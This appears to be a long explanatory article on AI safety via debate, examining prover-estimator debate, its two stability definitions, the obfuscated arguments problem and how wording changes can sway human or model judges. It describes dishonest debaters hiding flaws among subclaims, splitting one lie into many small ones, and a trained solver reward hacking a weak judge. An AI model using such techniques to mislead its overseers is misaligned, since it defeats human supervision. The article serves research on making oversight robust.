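# What counts as a small perturbation of a natural-language argument

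## Debate, human judges and the question of small changes

AI safety via debate is a method for training and supervising AI systems. Two systems argue over the answer to a question, and a judge decides which made the better case. That decision sets each system's reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* for tasks too complicated for a person to do or check unaided. For example, someone who cannot tell whether a long proof is correct may still be able to tell whether a single line is valid once the opposing system points to it.

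In the basic game, both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. One side's gain is the other's loss, so each debater has a reason to look for faults in the opponent's case. The hope that honesty wins under these rules depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They regard this as an empirical question to be tested in each setting.

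Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would side with him. Alice replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange goes on until one debater has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. Many relevant considerations never come up, such as Bali's beaches or the merits of Hawaii. All the possible points and counterpoints form a branching tree, and the debate follows a single path through it. That path is evidence about the whole tree only because a strong opponent could have steered the debate toward a weak branch. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A novice who could never evaluate a professional's move can still watch two strong players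 finish the game and see who has the higher score.

### Who judges

In the original proposal, the judge is a person. Because people's time is expensive, Irving and colleagues suggested training a model to predict human verdicts, and many later studies use a language model as the judge from the start. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on competition-style mathematics problems. The model wrote solutions and, in a second role, criticized them, while a weaker model that stayed fixed during training acted as judge. The judge voted eight times on each exchange, and the reward was the share of votes for the solution, so six votes earned 0.75. Without the critic, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With the critic, the judge could distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones for much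 longer.

A language model costs less than a human judge but does not reliably react to arguments as a person would. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical topic, before and after reading a debate. About half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while people given a single expert's argument for one answer did not improve. Language models did not improve consistently. GPT-5.2 rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop small enough to be chance. A model's reaction to an altered argument is therefore only weak evidence of how people would react.

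### How little of the argument a judge sees

When a question is much larger than one about a vacation, a debater has to break the claim into subclaims, which are smaller claims whose truth settles the larger one according to some rule. The subclaims and the rule together are called a decomposition. The decomposition is recursive because the debaters then pick one subclaim, break it down in the same way, and repeat this until they reach a subclaim simple enough for the judge to decide by looking at it.

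*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the process with a large change to a piece of software. One debater wrote the code and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coder defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer picks one step, a call to a library (code that other people wrote), and claims that the library behaves differently. The coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer answers that the live system runs a different version than the one documented. The judge can now check in a minute which version is running, without understanding the rest of the code.

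The share of the argument that the judge has to check shrinks quickly with depth. If every claim breaks into ten subclaims and the debaters go four levels down, there are 10,000 claims at the bottom, and the judge decides one of them. Writing out the full argument is often infeasible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version of a computation that a person could follow may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own version is short.

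*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical bound on how little reading can be enough for a judge. Suppose a computation has about a million elementary logical steps. One debater writes down the result of every step, and the other either accepts them all or points to one as wrong. The judge reads the pointer, which takes 20 bits, then the disputed result and the two values that went into it, 23 bits in total. In general, the amount the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the computation's length. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited ability and that the judge reads each bit without error.

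People sometimes misread sentences. When a judge sees only one sentence out of ten thousand, how its wording affects the judge also affects the verdict on the whole argument.

Recursion also has a known weakness, called the obfuscated arguments problem. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates they ran between people on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater can often hide a flaw among subclaims where neither side can find it. Even if both debaters know that the conclusion is false, the honest one cannot name the bad subclaim and can say only that each has a small chance of being wrong. Whichever subclaim the judge checks will almost certainly be correct.

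### Why the size of a change became a question

Prover-estimator debate, the protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation*, responds to that problem. One debater, the prover, supplies the subclaims. The other, the estimator, assigns a probability to each subclaim and no longer has to find the flaw. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it claims is wrong, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If a large set of subclaims looks suspicious, the estimator can lower the probability of each one slightly.

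The same small doubt can defeat an honest argument if the conclusion depends on every probability being exactly right. The guarantee that an honest prover can win therefore covers only stable arguments, in which small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims change the probability of the larger claim only slightly. If the prover can find no stable decomposition, the protocol rejects the argument even when it is correct. This makes the protocol less useful rather than less safe, but the loss could be large. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which sets out how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) note that the protocol is not much use if stability fails for a large share of the questions that matter. Nobody knows how large that share is. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) prove that stable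 arguments exist where there are enough independent pieces of evidence, but they leave open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend. The Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the total at £27 million and the first round at 60 grants, from more than 800 applications. The project's research priorities, in the Institute's *Cognitive Science*, include a request for experiments with human subjects on how "small perturbations" affect protocols such as debate. The Institute argues that these protocols depend on stability, which it describes loosely as small changes in inputs not producing drastically different outputs. It says that proving a protocol stable may be impossible, so researchers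 should test it on people. The Institute knows of no prior work on the question, and it does not define what makes a perturbation small.

A perturbation is any change to an argument, whether to its probabilities or to its text. The omission matters because the theory concerns probabilities, while an experimenter can only edit the text and observe the verdict. The experimenter cannot directly lower a judge's probability for a subclaim from 0.90 to 0.88. If the verdict flips after an edit that left the evidence unchanged, that is a sign of fragility. But if the edit removed a reason to believe the claim, the judge was right to respond to it. The verdict alone is not enough to distinguish these cases, so the experimenter needs an account of which edits are small before the experiment begins.

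There is little doubt that wording can move judges. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, count biased and context-sensitive judgement among the main bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. In early runs of the Google experiment, before Kenton and colleagues limited the critic's word count, the critic's output grew longer and longer and it won almost every exchange against the machine judge. In October 2026, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues reported a large test on people in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. Each of 369 participants read one debate about a detective story and named the culprit. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's turns, for instance to make them longer or add jargon, and verdicts moved toward the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points. But the researchers were looking for rewrites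 that sway judges. They kept a rewrite only if it moved at least one of six language-model judges toward the rewritten side and moved none away, and the longer versions contained an additional supporting reason. They did not select for small edits, so the shift could reflect fragile judges, large edits or some of both.

The problem hardly arises with images. Irving and colleagues used pictures in their first experiment to avoid the complexities of language. Two debaters showed a machine judge six pixels of a handwritten digit, one at a time, and argued about which digit it was. A gray-scale picture is a grid of numbers, commonly from 0 for black to 255 for white, so raising one pixel from 200 to 203 is a change of size 3. One can measure the change to the whole picture by taking the largest change at any pixel or by adding up all the changes. The two measures may rank two alterations differently,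 but anyone who has the original and altered pictures can compute either measure without knowing what the pictures show. Very small numerical changes are also usually hard to see. For example, hardly anyone will notice if every pixel gets one step brighter.

Text has no such scale. "The drug is now safe" and "the drug is not safe" differ by one letter. A thorough rewording, on the other hand, can replace nearly every word of a sentence and leave a reader believing just what she believed before. One can count altered letters or words, and the count is perfectly exact, but it measures the wrong thing. (Researchers who try to fool text classifiers with altered sentences have run into the same trouble.)

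### A running example

A small argument makes the difficulty concrete. The claim is that a drug lowers blood pressure, and the debater who defends it offers three subclaims:

- S1: A trial of 400 patients found lower pressure in the treated group.
- S2: Every patient whose pressure rose again had stopped taking the drug.
- S3: The drug blocks a receptor that tightens blood vessels.

The claim stands if at least two of the three subclaims are true, so it survives if only S2 is false but falls if only S1 is true. A pharmacologist would ask for more evidence, but this rule keeps the example simple. In a recursive debate, the judge might never see the three subclaims together. If the debaters single out S1, the judge reads S1 or a smaller claim beneath it about how the trial measured pressure.

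An experimenter can perturb this argument through its text in four main ways. One is to paraphrase, using different words that competent readers accept as saying the same thing in context. Another is to substitute a logically equivalent statement, which by logic alone is true exactly when the original is. The experimenter can also leave out a detail or shift the emphasis. Here is one edit of each kind, with the rest of the argument unchanged.

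| Kind of edit | Original | Edited version |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | S1: A trial of 400 patients found lower pressure in the treated group. | In a 400-patient trial, the people who got the drug had lower blood pressure. |
| Logical equivalence | S2: Every patient whose pressure rose again had stopped taking the drug. | If a patient had not stopped taking the drug, that patient's pressure did not rise again. |
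| Omission | S1: A trial of 400 patients found lower pressure in the treated group. | A trial found lower pressure in the treated group. |
| Emphasis | S3: The drug blocks a receptor that tightens blood vessels. | Crucially, the drug blocks a receptor that tightens blood vessels. |

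## What the theory means by a small change

In prover-estimator debate, the prover scores by catching the estimator in an error. Whenever the prover picks a subclaim to continue with, it must say whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. Suppose the estimator gave a subclaim a probability of 0.4, and the prover said this was too low. In the next round, the prover breaks that subclaim down further, and the estimator's new numbers imply a probability of 0.9 for it. The prover earns a reward proportional to the difference of 0.5. If the new numbers had implied 0.2, the prover would have lost in proportion to the difference. In the last round, the judge's decision replaces the new numbers. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

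### Two definitions of stability

Brown-Cohen and colleagues have defined stability in two ways. Three later co-authors found an error in the main theorem of the June 2025 preprint, and their fix, in the July 2026 version, changed the definition. Most of the public discussion of the protocol dates from 2025 and concerns the older definition, so a reader needs both.

Both definitions start from the correct answers, where a true subclaim has probability 1 and a false one has probability 0. Each probability can then move away from its correct value by at most a small amount, ε (epsilon). The decomposition is stable if the larger claim's probability never moves by more than ρε, where ρ (rho) is a fixed limit on how much the decomposition magnifies errors. For example, if ε = 0.1 and ρ = 2, subclaims that are each off by 0.1 can shift the larger claim's probability by at most 0.2.

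The 2025 definition, (ε, ρ)-stability, requires the conditional probability of each subclaim to stay within ε of the correct value, whatever the answers to the earlier subclaims were. This conditional probability is the chance that the subclaim is true given those answers. The 2026 definition, ρ-stability, applies the limit to marginal probabilities instead. A subclaim's marginal probability is its chance of being true when one ignores the other subclaims.

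The difference matters when subclaims can fail together. Suppose two forecasters both give S1 and S2 a probability of 0.9 each. The first thinks the subclaims are independent, while the second thinks they are either both true or both false, perhaps because the same clinic supplied both sets of records. If S1 were false, the first would still give S2 a probability of 0.9, but the second would give it 0. The forecasters therefore have the same marginal probabilities but different conditional ones. The older definition excludes the second forecaster, because that forecaster's conditional probability for S2 differs from the first's by far more than ε. The corrected definition requires the conclusion to hold for both.

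### The running example

If all three subclaims of the drug argument are true and ε is 0.1, each subclaim's probability drops from 1 to 0.9. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two subclaims hold is 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972, a loss of 0.028. Under a stricter rule that required all three subclaims, the chance would be 0.9³ = 0.729, a loss of 0.271. The main theorem of the 2025 preprint used ρ = 1/2, which allows a loss of 0.05, so only the two-out-of-three rule passes.

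The corrected definition also covers related failures, so ρ depends on the worst pattern of failures. Suppose each pair of subclaims (S1 and S2, S1 and S3, S2 and S3) fails together in a separate 5% of cases. Each subclaim is still false in 10% of cases, but the larger claim now fails in 15%. No pattern makes it fail more often, because each failure of the claim requires at least two subclaims to fail, and the subclaims' failure rates add up to only 30%. So ρ is 0.15 / 0.1 = 1.5. If the claim requires all three subclaims, the worst pattern is one in which their failures never coincide. The claim then fails in 30% of cases, and ρ is 3.

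A rule's ρ can change when the correct answers change. If S2 is false, S1 and S3 are still enough to support the drug claim, but both are now needed. The table gives the largest loss for each case when no subclaim's probability moves by more than 0.1.

| Rule and correct answers | Loss if failures are unrelated | Loss in the worst pattern | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of three required, all true | 0.028 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
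| Two of three required, S2 false | 0.19 | 0.20 | 2 |
| All three required, all true | 0.271 | 0.30 | 3 |

Under the corrected definition, ρ cannot be 1/2 or any other value below 1 if any combination of wrong subclaims can overturn the larger claim. The failures needed to overturn it could all happen together with probability ε, and the larger claim would then move by ε as well.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) shows that the corrected notion is equivalent to fractional block sensitivity, an established quantity in theoretical computer science. This gives a simple way to calculate ρ. Each subclaim gets a weight, chosen so that any set of changes that would overturn the claim has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is ρ. In the two-out-of-three case with all subclaims true, a weight of 1/2 each is enough, so ρ is 1.5.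 If all three are required, each needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 3.

Errors can multiply with depth. Suppose a debate goes down four levels and every claim has ρ = 1.5. An error of 0.01 in every subclaim at the bottom shifts the top claim by at most 0.01 × 1.5⁴, or about 0.05. If instead every claim rests on ten subclaims and needs all of them, ρ is 10, and the same error at the bottom is enough to overturn the top claim completely. So no value of ε is small for every argument, because how small a change has to be depends on the decomposition and the number of levels.

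Two features of the definition limit what an experiment on judges can test directly. First, the wording of the subclaims stays fixed, and only the probability attached to each one changes. An experimenter who rewords S1 has replaced it with a new subclaim, and the definition doesn't determine how close the judge's probabilities for the two will be. Second, the theorem concerns small departures from the correct answers, which are all 0 or 1, while a real judge may start at 0.7 for a true subclaim. Moving that judge from 0.7 to 0.65 is a small change, but both values are more than 0.1 away from the correct answer of 1.

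### Why an honest prover needs stability

Without stability, a dishonest estimator can split one large lie into many small ones. For example, a true claim might rest on ten subclaims, all required, each of which rests on ten more, and so on for four levels. The estimator gives the top claim a probability of 0.35, then gives each of its ten subclaims 0.9. Multiplying the ten 0.9s gives about 0.35, so the numbers are consistent and the prover earns nothing.

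The prover takes one of the subclaims and correctly says that 0.9 is too low. The estimator gives each of its ten parts 0.99, which is again consistent. On the next level it gives 0.999, and on the last 0.9999. When the judge rules that the bottom subclaim is true, the prover has caught an error of only 0.0001, although the estimator's lie about the top claim was off by 0.65.

In a stable decomposition, the error can't shrink that quickly. If every claim rests on three true subclaims and needs two of them to hold, errors can grow by a factor of at most 1.5 with each level up, so they can shrink by at most the same factor with each level down. To support 0.35 for the top claim, the estimator has to misstate at least one subclaim by 0.43 or more. At each level, the honest prover picks the subclaim with the largest error. After four levels, an estimator that has stayed consistent is still off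 by about 0.13 on the subclaim that reaches the judge. If it switches to honest numbers earlier, the consistency check catches it at that level.

One catch of that size is enough, because Brown-Cohen and Irving make the rewards grow from round to round, so that a win in a late round outweighs everything the prover may have lost before it. The rewards have to grow more steeply if the prover must be able to punish smaller errors. By choosing how steeply they grow, the designer of a debate also chooses how stable the prover's arguments have to be.

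### Why only completeness depends on it

Completeness is the guarantee that an honest prover can win. It requires a stable decomposition and a prover that can answer every subclaim correctly. Soundness is the guarantee against a dishonest prover. An honest estimator can hold down such a prover's average reward using not much more computation than the prover uses, whether or not the decomposition is stable.

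Brown-Cohen and colleagues use prime numbers to illustrate the obfuscated arguments problem, an obstacle to soundness. Suppose the prover claims that a number with hundreds of digits is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly show that the claim is false with a standard test, but nobody knows a practical way to find the two factors. The prover divides the possible range of the smaller factor into, say, a hundred intervals and claims that none contains a factor. The claim is false for one of the intervals, but neither debater knows which.

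The estimator can give each interval a probability of 0.99 and hold that exactly one of the hundred fails, which fits a probability of 0 for the whole claim. The prover must then pick an interval and say whether 0.99 is too low or too high. If it says "too low", it gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the remaining case, so it earns nothing on average. If it says "too high", the gains and losses swap, and the average is again zero. The estimator's probabilities need not match the truth about each interval. It is enough that the prover cannot tell how they are wrong, which does not depend on stability.

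This also hurts honest provers. Suppose the number is prime and the prover offers the same hundred subclaims, now all true. A dishonest estimator can give the same 0.99 for each interval, and the prover can gain no more than 0.01 by challenging one. The debate looks just as it did when the claim was false, so a protocol that accepted this argument would have to accept the false one too. Prover-estimator debate therefore rejects both. The honest prover can still win if it finds at least one other decomposition that is stable, and training should teach it to use that one.

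This protocol is sound on average over many questions. Dishonesty is therefore a losing strategy in training, but a given debate may still fail to expose a false claim.

### Voting over independent evidence

The 2025 preprint contained a method for producing stable arguments, based on John von Neumann's work in the 1950s on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. The prover replaces each question for the judge with several questions that bear on the same fact, and the majority answer counts. For S1, the evidence might be the clinic's readings, the patients' home monitors and their own doctors' records. If each source is wrong with probability 0.1 and the errors are unrelated, a majority of three is wrong with probability 0.028. The probability falls to about 0.009 with five sources and about 0.0003 with eleven.

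The recipe depends on the errors being unrelated. Each piece of evidence must be very likely to be right even when the others are known to be wrong. If all three sets of blood-pressure readings came from the same faulty batch of cuffs, they would all be wrong together, and a majority vote would be no more reliable than a single set. A forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, calculates that if the errors have a correlation of only 0.01, no amount of evidence is worth more than about 100 independent pieces.

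A judge cannot find such a link by checking the pieces of evidence one at a time, because each looks as reliable as it would if it were independent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that the judge needs other knowledge, such as where the evidence came from. In the example, the judge would need to know who supplied the cuffs.

The theorem behind the recipe used the older definition of stability and no longer appears in the corrected paper. It could not have been kept unchanged, because it gave ρ = 1/2. Voting still helps, but it now does so by keeping ρ below 2 when all the evidence is true, however many pieces there are. With eleven pieces, a majority rule has a ρ of about 1.83, while a rule that requires all eleven has a ρ of 11. The corrected definition already allows for related failures, so this limit holds even when the pieces do not fail independently. Independence still matters because,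 if one faulty batch of cuffs lies behind most of the evidence, the majority may be wrong about the fact it is taken to show.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, use a property closely related to stability. They call a computation robust if its output stays the same when a small fraction of its human answers are wrong. To make a task robust, they suggest asking several people or rephrasing the question, then taking the majority answer. Rephrasing would help when a judge is confused by one particular wording, but it would do little when the judge lacks the relevant knowledge and gives the same wrong answer to every version.

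### Proofs and other long chains

When Brown-Cohen and Irving presented the protocol in 2025, a reader asked for an example of a claim that might have no stable argument. Beth Barnes, who had run the earlier debates on physics questions, answered in the comments. She read the definition as requiring the error in a claim to be smaller than the largest error among its subclaims. On her reading, the definition rules out every argument in which errors add up, including any proof that needs all its steps to be correct.

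Irving did not dispute this, but replied that stability is one of three requirements. The argument also has to be compact, and the prover has to know the correct answers to its subclaims. Without the last requirement, he pointed out, stability would be easy to get, because one could rewrite almost any problem in an algebraic form that provides plenty of independent evidence. But the prover could not answer the new subclaims.

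More broadly, Barnes did not think the protocol solved the examples of obfuscated arguments she had originally described, because she had always seen the problem as one of completeness. Anyone can keep out false arguments by rejecting everything that looks fragile, but it is hard to do that and still accept honest arguments that look just as fragile. She allowed that the honest debaters in her physics experiments might have used the wrong tactics, and could perhaps have built less fragile cases from independent lines of evidence. Irving agreed with her overall assessment and said he wanted more experiments with people.

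The 2026 correction weakens Barnes's objection a little. Since ρ is now at least 1, errors may grow from one level to the next, and a short argument that needs both of its two subclaims has a ρ of only 2. Long proofs remain out of reach, even if they are repeatedly halved so that no single step has a ρ above 2. A proof of a million lines takes 20 rounds of halving, so errors could still grow by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million.

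Li and colleagues show that a better protocol of the same general kind would not help. In their protocol, the first debater splits a claim into subclaims and commits to an answer for each. The opponent can object that the decomposition is too sensitive, and if the decomposition's ρ is above an agreed limit, the first debater loses at once. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to the weights that define ρ, and the debate continues there.

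Their example is a claim that is true if most of the published papers in a field support it. If the debater says that two thirds of the papers do and the claim is false, it must have miscounted at least a quarter of the papers it cites as support. Checking one of those papers at random therefore exposes the lie with probability at least 1/4, and ρ is 4. If the debater relies on 50 papers out of 99, a single error could overturn the claim, and the opponent might have to check all 50.

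Over d levels, one run of this protocol catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, so the debaters have to repeat it about ρᵈ times or somewhat more. With ρ = 4 and four levels, ρᵈ is 256, while a full check of a tree with 99 branches at every claim would cover about 96 million subclaims. For an argument that needs every subclaim, ρᵈ is the size of the whole tree, and the debate saves no work. Li and colleagues also prove that the opponent and the judge together need at least about ρᵈ questions to human judgment under any protocol that treats this judgment as a black box, which gives answers without showing how it reached them.

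The bound applies to an opponent that cannot see directly where the flaw is. A debater with unlimited ability can point straight to the bad line, so a million-line proof is no harder for it than a short one. Real debaters fall between these two cases. Barnes hoped for a protocol that could recognize when the debaters understand an argument well enough to find the faulty part quickly, and that would then accept long, unstable arguments. Li and colleagues leave open whether the opponent's own ability to solve the subclaims could be used this way.

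## From reworded text to changed probabilities

All of these results treat the judge as a black box that takes in a question and returns an answer. But a person who reads a reworded argument reaches a verdict in several steps. She may understand the new text differently, and this may change how probable she finds each subclaim. She then combines those probabilities into a verdict, using either the decomposition's rule or some habit of her own.

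Stability covers only the last step, from the subclaim probabilities to the probability of the larger claim. How much a new wording changes the subclaim probabilities is a separate question about people, or about the models used in their place.

In their formal model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues represent human judgment as an oracle, a function that takes a string of bits and returns 0 or 1. S1 and its paraphrase are different strings, so the function can return 1 for one and 0 for the other without contradicting the model. The theorems also define truth as whatever the function returns. If a judge accepts S1 in one wording and rejects it in the other, the theorems still hold, but truth as they define it depends on the wording, which is arguably worse than the theorems failing. Only experiments can support the extra assumption that judges give paraphrases the same answer.

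### Three ways around the guarantee

An edit can change a subclaim's probability too much, alter the argument's structure, or sway the judge without changing any stated probability.

In the simplest case, the probability moves too far. Suppose S1 is true and a judge gives it a probability of 0.95, then lowers that to 0.80 after the experimenter deletes "of 400 patients". If ε is 0.1, the new value is out of range. A weaker guarantee still applies, because the definition holds for every ε. With all three subclaims true, ρ is 1.5, so errors of up to 0.2 can lower the drug claim's probability by at most 0.3, compared with at most 0.15 for errors of up to 0.1.

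A single conjunction can change an argument's structure. "A trial of 400 patients found lower pressure in the treated group because the drug blocks a receptor that tightens blood vessels" merges S1 and S3 and adds the claim that the receptor explains the result. The merged sentence can be false even if both original subclaims are true. The structure also changes if the debater's introduction originally says that any two of the findings would be enough, and an edit makes it say that the findings together prove the point. This replaces the two-out-of-three rule with one that requires all three, which lowered the drug claim's probability from 0.972 to 0.729 in the earlier calculation, even though no subclaim's probability changed. Since ρ is specific to a particular decomposition, the original and edited versions are different arguments, and it makes little sense to ask how close their wordings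 are.

An edit can also make the subclaims look connected, for instance by mentioning that one clinic supplied the records for both S1 and S2. The corrected definition allows for this, but its limit is tight only when the judge is nearly right about each subclaim. Suppose all three subclaims are true and a judge gives each a probability of 0.7. The drug claim gets 0.784 if she thinks they are independent, and 0.7 if she thinks they are either all true or all false. With errors of 0.3, stability guarantees only that the claim stays at 0.55 or above, which is too loose to rule out a drop from 0.784 to 0.7.

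Finally, a judge might give every subclaim 0.9 both before and after someone inserts "Crucially" into S3, yet accept the drug claim only in the edited version. That judge is not following the decomposition's rule and may be going by an overall impression. There is evidence that impressions matter. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations make readers more confident in a model's answer whether or not it is right (summarized in Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026, *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*).

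Stated probabilities are also coarse, so they can stay the same when a judge's confidence changes. In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, Adam Kucharski reports the results of an online quiz he ran, in which people put percentages on phrases such as "likely". More than half of the answers were multiples of 10, almost a third ended in 5, and one person in five rounded every answer. A judge whose confidence slips from 0.90 to 0.88 will probably say 90% both times. A yes-or-no verdict can exaggerate a small change, since it can flip when a judge goes from 0.51 to 0.49. An experiment that records only verdicts can't distinguish such a judge from one who has really changed her mind. It would need probabilities for the subclaims and for the larger claim, from enough judges that the rounding averages out.

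### What probability words show

The best-measured link between wording and numbers is for single words and short phrases that express probability. In 1951 Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, discovered that when his office called a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia "a serious possibility", readers took the phrase to mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. *How likely is 'likely'?* (2026), an analysis that Anthropic's model Claude produced from Kucharski's data, recounts the episode and shows that people still interpret such phrases differently. The data cover 5,174 people and 19 phrases. The table compares some of their readings with the ranges that British intelligence assessments officially use.

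| Phrase | Median reading | Official British range |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 20% | 25–35% |
| May happen | 40% | none |
| About even | 50% | none |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 40–50% |
| Likely | within the official range | 55–75% |
| Probable | within the official range | 55–75% |
| Almost certain | within the official range | 95–100% |

The spread varies even more than the medians. The middle half of the answers were all 50% for "about even" but spanned 35 percentage points for "realistic possibility". Most people took "realistic possibility" to mean about 60%, but a sizeable minority read it as a warning and put it below 30%.

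Swapping one probability word for another sometimes changes little. In the quiz, 53% of respondents picked "likely" over "probable" as meaning a higher chance, which is close to an even split. Other swaps that look like paraphrases have a larger effect. Suppose a critic of the drug writes, "There is a realistic possibility that pressure rises again within a year," and an experimenter changes this to "Pressure may rise again within a year." Both sentences leave the matter open, and many readers would accept one as a paraphrase of the other, but the median reading falls from 0.60 to 0.40. That shift of 0.20 is twice the ε of 0.1 in the running example. Two readers of the original sentence may easily differ by more than that, so an experiment must either use many readers, with one group seeing the original and another the edit, or show both versions to each reader.

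Adding a logically redundant phrase to a claim may make the claim seem less probable. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, cite a 1995 finding by the psychologists David Budescu and Thomas Wallsten that people tend to average several probability terms in one statement. People put "likely" at around 70%, according to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (2022), and "possible" at about 37% on average in the older studies that Petridis and colleagues used as their benchmark. Anything likely is also possible, so changing "likely" to "likely, and certainly possible" should not lower the probability. But a reader who averaged "likely" and "possible" would lower it from around 70% to about 54%.

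Negation has a similar effect. If "likely" and "unlikely" were exact opposites, their average readings would add up to 100%. In the human benchmark they add up to 85%. Suppose a debater changes "this is likely to be true" to "this is unlikely to be false". If readers give both words their average values, the implied probability rises by 15 points, say from 70% to 85%. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 language models to rate the same words, and the models' readings for this pair added up to almost 96%. For the models, the same edit would raise the probability by about 4 points. An experimenter who tested the edit on a model first might classify it as small, even though people could react to it strongly.

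Models differ from people on other words too. The largest gap in that study was for "possible", which the models put at 51% on average, against 37% for people. For "likely", researchers who ran another comparison wrote in Fortune (2026) that a model might mean 80% where a human reader hears about 65%, but Petridis and colleagues found a much closer match. Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked it for a fitting word, and then separately asked what number the word stood for. GPT-5.5's answers were within 4.5 points of the original number on average. Llama 3 8B, a small older model, missed by almost 28 points, which is worse than answering 50 every time. Even for the best model, then, converting a number to a word and back changes it by about as much as many of the shifts an experimenter would want to call small.

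Duan and colleagues built a table of 115 expressions, with an average of 336 human ratings each, and used it to estimate language models' confidence from their wording. The method often worked to some degree, but for GPT-4o on grade-school mathematics problems, these estimates separated right answers from wrong ones worse than chance would.

These numbers describe how people read a word, which is only the first step from text to subclaim probability. A judge may understand that a debater is claiming 83% and still believe 40%, because she distrusts the debater. Context also changes how a word is read. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews evidence that the same word can suggest a different number depending on how common the event is. Belem and colleagues, whom Petridis and colleagues cite, found that language models give a word a higher number when it goes with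 a statement they already treat as true, and that this effect is much larger in models than in people. A fixed table of word values can help identify risky edits, but it can't replace asking the judges.

Putting the number in the sentence works better than giving readers a table of what probability words officially mean. In studies of climate reports, such a table reduced misreadings only slightly, according to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes an experiment in which 1,202 people came closer to the intended meaning when the text gave a numerical range, with or without the word, than when it gave the word alone. An experimenter can therefore hold this part of the wording fixed, but most of an argument's wording can't be replaced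 with numbers.

### Is a difference in probability the right unit?

So far, the size of a shift has been the difference between two probabilities, so a move from 0.50 to 0.55 is the same size as a move from 0.94 to 0.99. But the odds, meaning the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, rise from 1 to about 1.2 in the first case and from about 16 to 99 in the second. Statisticians often use the natural logarithm of the odds, because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. The log-odds rise by 0.20 in the first case and 1.84 in the second, so a judge who makes the second shift has moved as if she had received about nine times as much evidence.

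Chan and Darwiche (2002), in *When do Numbers Really Matter?*, studied this question for Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked events with a probability for each event given its causes. In one of their examples, changing a single entry from 0.02 to 0.036 changed a computed probability by 0.15. In another, an infinitesimal change to an entry changed the result by 0.5. They could set a general limit on the effect only by measuring changes as ratios of odds.

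The same thing can happen to a judge who reads about the blood-pressure trial. Suppose she initially gives the drug a 10% chance of working and thinks a working drug would pass such a trial 80% of the time. If the text leads her to think a useless drug would pass 1% of the time, the trial result raises her estimate to about 90%. If a different wording leads her to think 5%, the result raises her estimate only to 64%. A change of 0.04 in one probability changes her conclusion by 0.26. Measured in odds, each change is a factor of about five.

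*Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks* (2004), a later paper by Chan and Darwiche, uses a distance between whole probability distributions that builds on this idea. List every possible combination of true and false subclaims, and call each one ω. For each ω, divide its probability before the change, pr(ω), by its probability after the change, Pr(ω). The distance is

D = ln max pr(ω)/Pr(ω) − ln min pr(ω)/Pr(ω),

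where the maximum and minimum run over all combinations. If the distance is d, then the odds of any statement, given any evidence, change by a factor of at most eᵈ. For a single subclaim, D is simply the shift in log-odds, so it is 0.20 for the judge who goes from 0.50 to 0.55.

This distance also detects changes that don't affect any subclaim's own probability. The two forecasters from the previous section agree about S1 and S2 separately but disagree about whether they fail together. The Chan–Darwiche distance between them is infinite because one gives 0% to a combination (S1 true, S2 false) to which the other gives 9%. That is too strict for most experiments, because people do answer 0% and 100%, and any change to or from one of those answers counts as infinite.

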